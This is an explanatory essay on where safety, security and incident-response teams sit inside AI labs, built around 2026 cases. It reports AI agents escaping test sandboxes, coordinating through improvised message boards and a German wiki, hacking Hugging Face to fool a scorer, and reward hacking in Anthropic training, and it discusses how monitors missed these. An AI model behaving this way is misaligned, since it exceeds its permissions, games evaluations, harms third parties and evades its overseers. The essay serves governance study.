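# Where safety, security and incident response should sit inside AI developers

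## The three functions and the ways to place them

AI developers, also called labs, are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Each employs people who work out whether a model could do harm, people who keep thieves and intruders out of the company's computers, and people who take charge when something goes wrong. Someone has to manage these teams, pay them and listen to them, and sometimes a team will want to halt work that its own boss is eager to finish. Banks, car makers and NASA faced the same problem before AI developers did, and they often decided who should hear bad news about their own work after a disaster had happened.

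### What the functions do

The safety function assesses and reduces harm from a model's behaviour, capabilities and misuse. Much of this work is monitoring. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a case from February 2026, when Anthropic was training a model named Mythos Preview. Staff noticed that the model had begun to address notes to "the reviewer" in its code, on tasks where nobody had mentioned a reviewer. It was also adding many caveats to its answers to collect a reward meant for honesty. Both are signs of reward hacking, in which a model finds ways to score well in training without doing the task. Anthropic discarded three days of training, changed the tasks and resumed from an earlier copy of the model. Other safety staff monitor how customers use the models. Anthropic's threat intelligence team looks for people who use its models for fraud, surveillance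 or hacking and disrupts their activity. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) contains case studies of this work.

The security function protects the company's systems, data and model weights, which are the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone who copies them has the model. Typical security work, such as taking away access that people are used to, is dull and unpopular. In a hardening effort that began in April 2026, Anthropic cut the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data, and set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default.

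Incident response means detecting, containing and investigating a harmful or suspicious event, and telling those affected. If an engineer accidentally publishes a password along with some code, responders cancel the password, search the logs for anyone who used it, and inform the customers whose data it exposed. They then move on to recovery, which means restoring the systems and deciding when the stopped work may resume. Whoever makes that decision has real power, because the people waiting usually have a deadline. After several incidents in the summer of 2026, Anthropic paused the riskier practice tasks on which its unreleased models train by trial and error. Most of that training resumed some weeks later, but some tasks stayed paused until staff could review them by hand.

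Anthropic reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that models under test had reached the internet and then gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. These incidents involved all three functions. A security specialist wants to know why the test environment had an open connection, and a safety researcher wants to know why the model carried on. Responders have to end the run, work out what the model touched and contact the owners of the affected systems. The three groups need each other's knowledge, because network logs don't show whether a model thought it was in a simulation, and a researcher reading the model's reasoning may not realise that an address in it belongs to a third party.

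A month later, Anthropic attributed the events to "a failure of operational security" and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. OpenAI also had a test escape that summer and at first understood it "primarily as a security issue", as it wrote in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*. The first label matters because it determines who is called to respond.

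Work that involves more than one function can also be missed. Anthropic's security team directed a large hardening effort in the spring. It overrode research where necessary, and the company moved roughly 150 product engineers onto security, reliability and privacy. By Anthropic's own account, the effort missed evaluations, the tests of what a model can do, especially those run by outside firms. Evaluations are a tool of safety work that also needs good security, so the safety and security teams might each have thought the other was responsible for them, though Anthropic does not give that as the reason.

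### Where the functions can sit

The simplest option is to place the function inside the research or product team whose work it checks. Safety staff there attend planning meetings, see odd results the same day and can get a design changed while that is still easy. But they report to the manager responsible for the launch date, who also writes their appraisals, so a warning has to go through the person whose project it would delay.

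A company can instead put the function under a separate executive who reports to the chief executive. For security this is often a chief information security officer (CISO), and in banking the nearest equivalent for risk in general is the chief risk officer (CRO). The team gets its own budget and a boss who takes part in major decisions and whose reputation depends on the team's work. But the team no longer hears about plans in casual conversation. It has to ask for access, and it tends to learn of a plan only after it has been written down, which may be late. The team's independence is also limited, because the chief executive settles disagreements between the heads of research and safety and, like the head of research, wants to launch.

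Some companies place security or compliance staff under the legal department. Lawyers know when the law requires a company to disclose an incident, and a general counsel can usually reach the chief executive and the board quickly. But a company's lawyers are there to protect the company, and they have good professional reasons to limit what people write down and who can read it. Those limits slow warnings that engineers elsewhere need. Lawyers may also be unable to judge a technical danger, so discussion can shift from how dangerous something is to whether the company is liable for it.

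Any of these can also have a second reporting line, which gives the head of a function a formal right and duty to report to someone besides their manager, usually a committee of the board of directors. This lets a warning get past an unwilling manager, but directors are poorly placed to act on it. They commonly meet a few times a year and have other jobs, as the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) points out in its guide *The Three Lines Model* (December 2020). They can replace a chief executive, but they will rarely be available and informed when a training run goes wrong at night. The head of the function also still works for the same manager after going to the board.

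Safety and security can report to different executives, but the lowest-ranking person with authority over both may then be the chief executive. In that case, staff have to escalate an event like the test escapes to the chief executive before anyone commands the whole response.

All of these placements involve a trade-off between integration and independence. Integration means working inside the team whose work one checks, which provides information and early influence. Independence means that the team's managers do not control one's pay, budget, appointment or dismissal, which makes it possible to say no and keep one's job. More of one usually means less of the other, but how much less can vary. For example, a safety researcher can sit among the engineers every day while somebody outside the project sets that researcher's pay.

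### The three lines model

Most large companies that think formally about where to place these functions use terms that the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) set out in 2013 as "three lines of defense" and revised in *The IIA's Three Lines Model* (2020). People in the first line deliver the product and manage the risks that come with it. People in the second line provide expertise, and monitor and challenge the first line, in areas that the IIA says include information security and legal compliance. The third line is internal audit, which tests whether these arrangements work and answers to the board.

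In the revision, the IIA dropped the word "defense" and stressed that the lines are roles, not a plan for an organisation chart. One team, or even one person, may hold both first-line and second-line roles. Critics had complained that the 2013 version encouraged silos and suggested that risks pass through the three lines in sequence. *New Three Lines Model a Big Improvement*, a commentary from the compliance side, objected that the 2013 version put all of compliance in the second line and so overlooked the compliance officer's role in senior management.

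The IIA treats independence strictly. It allows a chief risk officer to report directly to the board, and notes that regulators may require this, but it holds that second-line roles are "never fully independent from management", whatever the reporting lines, because the people in them take part in decisions. In its guide, the IIA describes those who set limits and write risk policy as "in the kitchen making sausages". Internal auditors keep their independence by making no management decisions, and they must decline to vouch for any activity they have recently run.

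This is awkward for anyone who wants an independent team with the power to halt a dangerous training run, because halting a run is a management decision. By the IIA's logic, a team with that power cannot also give the board an independent opinion on whether the company halts runs when it should, so someone else has to give that opinion.

The single line between a team and its boss on an organisation chart can represent at least four separate things: who manages the team from day to day, who hears its warnings, who funds it, and who may stop work. The IIA separates some of these for the head of internal audit. The board hires and dismisses this person, approves and resources the audit plan, and can hold private sessions with no managers present, while a senior manager may still handle administration. The auditor's job does not include stop authority, the right to halt work without first getting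 the consent of those who run it.

A safety team could have a different mix of access, resources and authority. Its leader might brief a board committee every month while the head of research controls the team's share of the company's computing power, which it needs to run its tests. That team can reach the board but has little to report. Another might have money and access to the board but still need the research head's approval to pause anything. These limits appear in written decision rights, the rules on who may decide what, but not on the organization chart.

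Little research has tested whether companies that follow the three lines model have fewer accidents. The IIA's guide cites a 2020 Association of Certified Fraud Examiners study of workplace fraud, in which the typical loss was half as large at organisations with internal audit. This is weak evidence, because organisations that pay for auditors also differ in other ways, and the IIA represents the auditors. The same study's figures on how fraud was detected are more telling. Tips from people who happened to know something and had someone to tell uncovered 40 percent of the cases, while internal audit uncovered 15 percent and external audit 4 percent.

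### What a second team adds

*The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) provides the basic algebra for considering how much it helps to have two teams judge the same danger, and whether either should be able to stop work alone. People who judge projects reject some good ones and accept some bad ones. Suppose two judges each independently accept a given project with probability p. If both must accept, the project goes ahead with probability p². If one acceptance is enough, the probability is 2p − p², which is higher by 2p(1 − p), for good and bad projects alike. Changing the rule therefore reduces one kind of mistake and increases the other, as long as the judges' individual judgement stays the same.

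The same reasoning applies to stopping work. Suppose each of two teams recognises a real danger with probability q, and their mistakes are independent. If both must agree to stop the work, they stop the danger with probability q², and if either can stop it alone, the probability is 1 − (1 − q)². The figures below assume that q = 0.7 and that each team raises a false alarm over harmless work with probability 0.1. These values are illustrative and were not measured from real teams.

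| Rule | Real danger stopped | Harmless work stopped |
|---|---|---|
| One team decides alone | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Both teams must agree | 0.49 | 0.01 |
| Either team may stop | 0.91 | 0.19 |
| Either may stop, but half the time they judge identically | about 0.81 | about 0.15 |

In the second row, a company that adds a second team and requires its consent catches fewer dangers than it did with one team, 0.49 against 0.70. A safety team that needs the research head's agreement before it can pause a run is in roughly this position, and the research head probably has a lower q than the safety team.

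The rule that either may stop work causes many needless halts. If one piece of work in a hundred is dangerous, about 95 of every 100 halts under this rule interrupt something harmless, and the rule beats mutual consent only if a missed danger is more than about 42 times as bad as a needless halt. A catastrophe would easily meet that condition, but ordinary faults may not, and people who sit through many needless halts learn to dismiss alarms. Anthropic found a similar problem in 2026. Human reviewers had dismissed some correct warnings about flawed training tasks as false positives, so the tasks stayed in use longer than they should have.

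How a launch rule treats silence also matters. In an earlier version of their paper, Sah and Stiglitz (1985) showed that "both must approve" and "either may veto" are equivalent if communication requires no resources. In practice it does require them, and Sah and Stiglitz stress that it is never perfect. A lost message delays a launch that needs two approvals, but lets a launch go ahead if it needs only the absence of a veto.

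The basic predictions have held up in a large test, though in the distant field of mutual funds. *Organizational Structure as a Determinant of Performance* (Csaszar, 2012) examined more than 150,000 stock-picking decisions at 609 funds. Funds that required more of their managers to agree on a purchase bought fewer stocks, made fewer bad purchases and missed more good ones. A safety team that stops a launch may never learn whether it was right, while fund managers can soon tell from stock prices.

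Both the theory and the table's first three rows assume that the judges' mistakes are unrelated, which is doubtful for colleagues. If the two teams judge identically half the time, the chance of stopping a real danger is 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.91, or about 0.81, which halves the gain from adding the second team. Even people who never meet can share blind spots. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson tested 27 versions of one program that people at two universities had written independently from the same specification. The programs were individually very reliable over a million tests, but several failed on the same test substantially more often than independence would predict. Two teams at one lab read the same test results, so their mistakes are unlikely to be more independent. Having separate bosses protects a team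 from pressure but doesn't correct a flaw in a test that everyone relies on.

A second team can also make the first one lazier. Sah and Stiglitz showed that when every project must pass two judges, each sensibly relaxes a little because the other will also look. With the numbers above, if each team's chance of recognising a danger falls from 0.7 to about 0.45, the pair catch no more than one attentive team would alone. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, similarly warned that adding guards at nuclear sites can backfire. Guards may shirk because others are on duty, managers may take more risks because they feel protected, and one fault, such as a disloyal guard, may make the whole system fail. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a simple security system with increasing numbers of guards, and the results supported two of Sagan's three mechanisms.

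The same algebra applies to escalation, which means passing a warning up to someone with more authority. A warning that must go through three managers, each of whom forwards it with probability 0.8, reaches the top about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). Adding a second reporting line with a single link of the same quality raises the chance that the warning arrives by at least one route to about 0.90. These numbers are again illustrative, and they measure only whether somebody hears the warning. Even a perfectly reliable channel does not help if the person at the top cannot or will not stop the work.

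Companies do not publish figures for q, and most could not estimate it. Inquiries, court papers and companies' own accounts can sometimes establish who knew of the danger, whom they could tell, who had the power to act, and what changed afterwards. The effects of those changes are the hardest to interpret, because after a disaster a company tends to replace its managers, raise its safety budget and reorganise in the same year, and any of these could have contributed to a better record later.

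## OpenAI and Hugging Face: warnings that did not reach the people in charge

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI staff had seen signs of trouble three times, starting in late May. The company paused the tests after only one of the three, for about two days.

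OpenAI published a technical report on the incident on 26 August 2026, along with a shorter companion post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*. OpenAI describes the models' actions to the minute but says little about its own staff, identifying them only as "an internal team", "on-call response staff" and "leaders". It does not say which executives they worked under, so outsiders have to guess at part of the reporting structure behind the decisions.

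### Three warnings

The models worked as agents, each carrying out a long task step by step with tools such as a command line. OpenAI intended many of them to work alone and offline. During training in May, some agents whose tasks depended on missing files began leaving notes for one another on an internal server that supplied them with software, and by 26 May some had reached the internet. Around that time, an internal team saw an agent using the server as a message board and also saw forbidden internet access.

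By the end of May, somebody at OpenAI knew that the barrier around the agents leaked and that agents were passing messages. OpenAI doesn't say which team this was or whether it told anyone. If the team told no one, that may be because models in training often cheat and OpenAI patches most of the tricks it finds, so a researcher who sees another may treat it as a fault in the task. Moving the team under a different executive would probably have changed little, because its members would still have had to think the observation was worth reporting. A written rule that staff must report any unapproved internet access to the security team the same day might have helped more, by alerting that team about six weeks before the break-in.

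The security function got its own warning on 27 June, when a monitoring tool flagged agents scanning the research network. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym, a test of whether models can find and exploit weaknesses in software, and found that the agents were using the server as a message board and as a way into the network. The internal team had found much the same thing a month earlier, but nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that either group knew about the other. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

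The test itself helps explain that advice. Models in ExploitGym are supposed to attack software, and OpenAI had turned off the safeguards that would normally hold them back, to measure their full ability. Signs of hacking could therefore look like the test working. Security responders are also used to looking for an intruder, and there wasn't one. A specialist in alignment, the study of whether models do what their developers intend, might have asked why agents that should have been alone were sharing notes. OpenAI's account of the day mentions no such specialist.

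It is also unclear what power the on-call staff had. The word "advised" suggests that somebody else owned the decision, perhaps the team running the test. But the power to order a stop would not have helped the responders on 27 June, because they saw no need for one. The outcome could have been different if they had been required to consult an alignment researcher before dismissing the alert, or to send unusual findings to the head of incident response regardless of their own judgement. The second requirement would have brought the message board to the attention of the people who ran the next response.

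The agents' heavy traffic brought the server down late on 4 July. The next day, responders opened a security incident and found that someone or something had gained administrator control of the server. The agents had held that control since 26 June, the day before the earlier alert. Staff took the server offline, preserved its storage, cancelled the agents' credentials and started a rebuilt version with the known route blocked. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July.

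### The restart of 7 July

The restart was a recovery decision, and OpenAI seems to have made it with good evidence about the server and hardly any about the models. OpenAI wrote that the message board and its significance were "not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response".

This seems to conflict with the events of 27 June, when on-call responders found the message board, eight days before their colleagues opened the July incident. Both can be true if the finding stayed in the notes of an alert that staff had closed. In that case, the finding did not get from the on-call staff to their own leaders, who also did not hear about the May observation from another team. "Not apparent" could also mean that somebody mentioned the board but the leaders did not see why it mattered. The statement covers only the people who led detection and response. OpenAI has not said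 what the heads of research or safety knew.

The leaders apparently knew that the server had a flaw, that something had used it, and that staff had closed it, and on those facts their decision was reasonable. But the model behind most of the later activity had trained while the message board and the leak were available. OpenAI found afterwards that agents in one of the training runs that contributed to this model had increasingly probed their surroundings, and that some of this probing had earned them reward. Rebuilding the server could not remove that habit. Agents were on the internet again at 00:06 UTC on 8 July, at most about a day after the restart, and had a new message board later that day.

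Researchers could have contributed relevant facts before the tests resumed. ExploitGym's creators had said that some of its tasks might be impossible, and no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898. Ninety-three percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the July message board were among those 198. OpenAI also had monitors that read a model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out as it works) and flag signs of cheating or deception. It ran them on many training runs and on most of its internal coding work, but not on these evaluations. Removing the unsolved tasks and switching on the monitors would have been sensible conditions for a restart.

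If security and alignment staff must both agree before paused work restarts, either group can keep it paused over a danger the other has missed. Requiring both to agree to a pause has the opposite effect, because work continues when only one group recognises the danger. OpenAI could have introduced a joint restart rule without changing anyone's manager. The rule would still have depended on both groups having the relevant information, since an alignment lead who had never heard of the message board might also have approved the restart.

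Some of this is hindsight. OpenAI assembled its picture of the training runs after the breach, by searching millions of records of agents' work with monitors it had improved for the purpose. Nobody had that picture in early July. The company did have the May observation, the June finding and the old server's preserved storage, which were enough to raise the question but probably not to answer it. OpenAI's judgement of the lapse varies slightly between two documents it published on the same day. It wrote in the technical report that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, and in the companion post that they "should have".

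### The break-in and its discovery

The agents got into Hugging Face by combining previously unknown software flaws with credentials left exposed online. Between 11 and 13 July they ran commands on dozens of its servers and copied four private code repositories. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the new message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group.

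Hugging Face detected the intrusion and announced it on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the incident had affected OpenAI's data. Twelve days earlier, OpenAI's responders had found an internal server under hostile control during a hacking test. A log of unexplained model behaviour, shared between safety and security staff, might have led somebody to connect the two events. That would have been a lot to expect, though, because the responders presumably thought they had fixed the vulnerability.

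At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual activity linked to the same server software. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents gained administrator access to a research cluster and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool itself. Unlike the inaction in June, this delay occurred because staff had to work out what was happening and had no reliable way to halt every affected run at once. OpenAI has since described building one.

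On 20 July responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored outside the company. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of the credentials and had found the name of OpenAI's server in its own investigation. OpenAI publicly disclosed its involvement on 21 July. By 23 July staff reported that they had stopped all work involving that family of models, but they later found another version and shut it down on 29 July.

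Once the event looked like a break-in, the response worked fairly well. Security staff had the facts and could end the tests, executives received regular reports, and the affected company heard within about a day of the alert. In its first announcement, OpenAI (2026) called the event a security incident and said its security team had discovered the activity, but did not mention the warnings in May, June or early July. The disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own tests for similar cases.

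### Neither a safety nor a security incident

OpenAI explains the weak early response by saying that agents' behaviour can take forms that "do not always fit neatly within traditional safety or security incident categories". This explanation has some merit, since an agent that leaves its test environment to cheat is neither a customer misusing a model nor an intruder breaking in.

But a leak from a sealed network and the loss of administrator control over a server are both security events, whatever causes them. Fried and Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that many security experts think basic controls could have prevented many such incidents. Kai Chen, a research lead on OpenAI's alignment team, told Fried and Sabin that the models had improved faster than the company expected, but that it could also change some things internally. The novelty of the behaviour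 helps explain why the on-call staff misread it on 27 June, but it is a poor explanation for why forbidden internet access in May apparently led to no security response.

The choice of category also affected what outsiders learned. For about two months in 2026, OpenAI agents used DseWiki, a mostly inactive German-language programming wiki, to share tips on cheating in tests. Independent researchers counted more than 15,000 edits by the agents, and one agent posted a workaround when the site's moderators began deleting the pages in June (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*). OpenAI confirmed the episode in September, after Reuters reported it.

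OpenAI defended treating the two incidents differently by saying they were different kinds of event, SiliconANGLE reported. The Hugging Face breach had compromised the security of both companies, so it went through conventional incident response. The wiki activity looked to OpenAI like another instance of a type of misalignment it had already documented in its research. Yet in both cases agents had improvised a message board and used it to cheat. The wiki's moderators also had an interest in knowing who was filling their site, however OpenAI classified the activity.

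Unnamed employees gave Reuters a more damaging account of the wiki case. They said that they had known about it for weeks and that executives had pressured them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured employees, but that denial does not cover other executives. If the employees were right, the warning had reached people in charge and the staff had no effective way around them. If OpenAI knew about the wiki before 7 July, it also had one more reason to ask about the models before restarting the tests that month. The researchers found that the activity stopped abruptly after visitors linked to OpenAI came to the site, but OpenAI's first statement did not say what it had known or when.

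### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's main structural remedy is a misalignment protocol inside its existing AI Safety Incident Response Plan. The protocol will grade behaviours by severity and specify which ones staff must escalate, including attempts to cross a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents or runs. It will also set out which teams must join a response and who has the authority to pause or end work, isolate systems, notify affected parties and approve restoration.

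The responders found unauthorised coordination on 27 June, so a protocol that made it a trigger for escalation would have required them to escalate. Rules on restoration would have applied to the 7 July decision. But in August OpenAI wrote about most of the protocol in the future tense, and the incident plan it is extending did not prevent the earlier lapses. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* also has a section on detecting, triaging and investigating critical safety incidents. Another written procedure will help only if the person on call at a weekend knows about it and follows it.

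OpenAI has connected its chain-of-thought monitors to an alert system that aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity surfacing. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour, and the people paged may end the experiment. If the safety, security and research teams cannot conclusively establish within 30 minutes of the page that the alert is a false positive, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. It is also building a way to end evaluations automatically when nobody answers a page.

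In June the run continued unless somebody made a case for stopping it, whereas under the new rule a severe alert should lead to a pause unless staff can explain it away. OpenAI does not say what happens if the three teams disagree. Suppose each team independently recognises a real danger 70 percent of the time, the illustrative figure used earlier. If any one team can declare a false positive, the work pauses only when all three see the danger, which happens 34 percent of the time. If all three must agree to dismiss the alert, the chance of a pause is 97 percent. The strength of the 30-minute rule therefore depends heavily on how disagreements are settled, and the research team, which wants its results, has the most reason to prefer the weaker version, in which any one team can dismiss an alert.

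It's also unclear what counts as a false positive. The June alert was accurate, and the responders understood quite well what the agents were doing, but they thought it was acceptable during that test. Unless the severity rules override such judgements, a responder could still see real misbehaviour, call it an expected result and let the run continue.

OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have caught the first relevant activity and paged the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. That would be plenty of time if the decision had a 30-minute limit. However, OpenAI made the estimate itself, by testing its monitors on an incident whose details it already knew. Better detection would have helped, but staff had already detected the problem much earlier with weaker monitoring. The May observation came about six weeks before the breach, the June alert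 two weeks before and the July outage six days before.

Chain-of-thought monitoring may also become less useful. Nolan reported that OpenAI found the reasoning of its newer model, Astra, could reveal substantially less about potential misbehaviour. If monitoring misses more misbehaviour, the company will depend more on network alerts and on employees who notice something odd.

In September, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* gave those employees a formal way to report suspected misalignment. Fried and Sabin reported that any employee may flag a suspected case for review by the safety and alignment teams. OpenAI promised to publish cases within six business days if they are ready for disclosure and within twelve if they need a minor investigation, with more time for complex cases. If reviewers overrule an employee, the employee can take the matter to senior leadership.

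That would have suited the team that saw the agents in May, if its members thought the matter important enough to flag. It does less for the employees in the wiki case, who said executives were the obstacle. And because the framework deals with disclosure, a successful complaint leads to publication but does not by itself stop a run.

The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board sits above OpenAI's executives, and an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations to the company's leaders. Both helped review the investigation and its remedies, and the committee received regular briefings during the response. OpenAI does not say that either heard about the May or June events when they happened. Directors could hardly have decided on a Saturday in June whether to stop a test. But a standing duty to tell the committee about every escape from a test environment would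 have given managers a reason to collect such reports in one place.

OpenAI's later publications put more emphasis on proving that work is safe before it continues and on stopping it faster. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. That would put the burden of proof on the people who want to proceed, where it belongs after an incident. But the work that restarted on 7 July was an evaluation, so the requirement would have to cover evaluations as well as training.

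OpenAI set out its safeguards on 18 November in *Managing frontier AI risk*. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that the company now monitors all internal uses of its models that involve tools. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) adds that OpenAI can stop the output of research workloads within 35 seconds of an instruction, and that work halts automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. Faster stopping would have limited the damage on 19 July, but it would have made no difference on 27 June, when nobody gave the instruction to stop. The automatic halt could have worked as early as May, because it does not depend on anyone deciding that the event is serious.

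### What outsiders could examine

Everything known about OpenAI's internal decisions comes from the company or from unnamed employees. The METR and Redwood review covered the behaviour of the models, not those decisions. OpenAI first planned for the reviewers to spend two days on its premises, then invited them back twice, for six days in all. Each return visit led them to revise and expand their findings significantly, which suggests that two days would have produced a much poorer account.

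Wijk and colleagues had considerable but limited access. They read or analysed about 1,300 agent transcripts and 1.2 million message board entries, and spoke in some depth with nine researchers. They took no payment, though OpenAI gave them roughly $400,000 worth of free model use for the analysis. They could not query the model that drove most of the attack or search OpenAI's infrastructure for data themselves. There was also too much text to read without help, so they relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident, and could not rule out that it had misled them.

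The review did improve on OpenAI's first account, given in July, that the models were trying to get test solutions from Hugging Face. The reviewers concluded that the agents were mostly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI's August post likewise said that agents kept attacking after they had the answers because the scorer might judge them unfavorably. Hiding the answers better would therefore not have removed the main reason for the attack.

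OpenAI set the review period as 26 June to 13 July, and the reviewers concentrated on the last week. The agreed questions covered what the agents did, what reasons they gave, how they cooperated and whether they hid their actions. OpenAI could redact any non-public information beyond the terms of the engagement. The reviewers reported one redaction, about how the main model was trained and used, and said they had noted anything OpenAI removed that was important to their conclusions.

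In an earlier post, the reviewers had said that an independent investigation of a misalignment incident could examine whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would do worse things in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. The OpenAI review covered none of these questions about root causes. The question of a wider pattern soon proved important. The public learned about the wiki within two weeks of the review, and on 16 September OpenAI disclosed six more incidents. In one of them, models had used the same kind of internal server as a message board during training. OpenAI still considers the Hugging Face breach the most severe case of its kind.

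Nolan quoted critics who thought the arrangement could not be independent. The policy researcher Peter Wildeford compared it to a plane crash investigation in which the wreckage is already gone. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, pointed out that groups like METR need the labs' goodwill to keep getting access. Wijk and colleagues, however, found the staff forthcoming and called the exercise an excellent precedent. Both views can be right, since cooperative researchers made a useful study of the agents possible, but OpenAI still decided which questions its visitors could ask.

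The effect was greatest on the question of who knew what. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI closely, complained in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026) that the company's report contained essentially none of its employees' reasoning. The outside review could not supply it. The review period included the on-call advice of 27 June and the restart of 7 July, but the agreed scope excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its investigation process and its planned remedies, and none of its seven questions covered why staff had let the tests continue. The period also began after a team saw the agents communicating in May.

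## OpenAI: moving safety and security between executives

OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face break-in does not name the executives who ran safety and security at the time, but memos, departures and press reports show much of the structure. Since 2023, OpenAI has split up one safety team, closed at least three others and moved the rest between executives. In March 2026, about two months before staff saw agents reaching the internet, it put safety and security under different people.

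### From one team to several

OpenAI had a single trust and safety division until 2023. After its head, Dave Willner, stepped down that July, the company gave up looking for a replacement and created three teams instead, according to TechYes' *OpenAI split its trust and safety team* (2023). Safety Systems worked on deploying models safely, Preparedness assessed how dangerous they might be, and Superalignment studied how to align AI more intelligent than people.

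The Superalignment team lasted less than a year. OpenAI had promised it 20 percent of the company's computing power but dissolved it in May 2024, after its leaders Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike left, and moved the remaining members to other research teams. The AGI Readiness team, which advised on how prepared OpenAI and the world were for artificial general intelligence, closed that October when its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned. Some of its work went to the company's chief economist, and Brundage did not say where the team's other members would go, Fortune (2024) reported. In February 2026 OpenAI disbanded the Mission Alignment team and moved its seven employees to other teams, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*.

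These teams did different jobs, although critics often list their closures together as one retreat from safety. Superalignment did technical research, while Mission Alignment promoted the company's stated mission. Mission Alignment had seven people and did not test models, so closing it probably had little effect on whether a dangerous model got out.

Preparedness was closer to those decisions, and it kept changing leaders. Palazzolo reports in *OpenAI Removes AI Safety Leader Mądry, a Onetime Ally of CEO Altman* that Aleksander Mądry, who set up the team, moved to another research job in 2024. Another head stepped down in 2025. Dylan Scandinaro, whom OpenAI hired from Anthropic in February 2026 to run the team, held the job for about five months.

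The executives in charge of these teams also changed. In OpenAI's *Leadership updates* (2025), the chief executive, Sam Altman, made Mark Chen chief research officer, responsible for advancing both capability and safety. A year later, The Information reported on a memo that moved the safety teams under Chen and the security function under the company's president, Greg Brockman.

In July 2026, the month of the break-in, Chen merged safety with research. According to Zeff in Wired, the safety teams now report to Mia Glaese, previously head of alignment, who became vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, head of safety systems since 2024, left the company, and Saachi Jain became interim head.

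### Who had authority over both functions

The reporting structure matters for the July incident because security staff made the restart decision without facts that alignment researchers could have given them. If security and alignment research reported to different executives, only someone above both executives could have ordered the teams to work together.

That person was probably Altman. An organisation chart that The Information updated on 16 July shows Brockman reporting to Altman. Altman announced Chen's promotion in 2025, which suggests that Chen reported to Altman too, but Chen could have reported through Brockman.

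It is also unclear whether Brockman still ran security by then. Fidji Simo, who led the company's product work, went on medical leave in April, and several top executives took over her duties, according to Axios' *OpenAI reshuffles as top execs step back for health reasons* (2026). Brockman got the product teams. When Simo stepped down in July, he kept them and also took charge of go-to-market strategy. Reports of these changes do not mention security.

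| Work | Executive in charge, summer 2026 | How certain |
|---|---|---|
| Safety teams | Glaese, within Chen's research organisation | Reported from Chen's memo |
| Security | Brockman | Reported in March, unconfirmed after April |
| Investigations of misuse, and legal | Jason Kwon, chief strategy officer | Stated by Kwon in September |

If Brockman did keep security, he was responsible for protecting OpenAI's systems as well as for its products and sales. His commercial role was substantial. The Information's *Brockman Pushes OpenAI Toward Cybersecurity* reports that in August he told the chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, that her time at OpenAI was ending. In that case, a security chief who wanted to take a product offline would have had to ask the executive responsible for selling it. But an executive with that much authority can also make product teams fix security problems.

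The separation between safety and security does not by itself explain the early failures, because there is no sign that staff asked leadership for a decision and could not get one. A shared boss below Altman would have helped only if that person had required safety and security staff to share unexplained findings with each other.

### The dispute over Preparedness

In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded Preparedness at the end of July. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) follows that account, in which senior staff in existing teams took over Preparedness's work, with separate people responsible for biological and cyber risks. Nobody seems to have lost a job. Scandinaro moved to studying the implications of self-improving AI.

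OpenAI denied the report on 18 August. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told The Next Web. The spokesperson added that research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement reported to Jain, the head of safety. The Next Web acknowledged that it should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report.

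The two accounts agree that different people lead the work on each kind of risk, but disagree about whether those people still form a team. If OpenAI's version is right and the leaders all report to Jain, at least one person can compare their findings and notice when several moderate risks add up to a serious one. But the spokesperson named no successor to Scandinaro, and Jain has other safety work to run. OpenAI may therefore have kept the team but lost the senior person whose main job was to judge whether a model had become too dangerous.

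Brockman also defended the changes as a reorganisation. Calcalist's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks* quotes him as saying they would create "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development." Unlike Chen's account of the July merger, Brockman's includes security, but it does not explain how a security specialist and a safety researcher would settle a disagreement.

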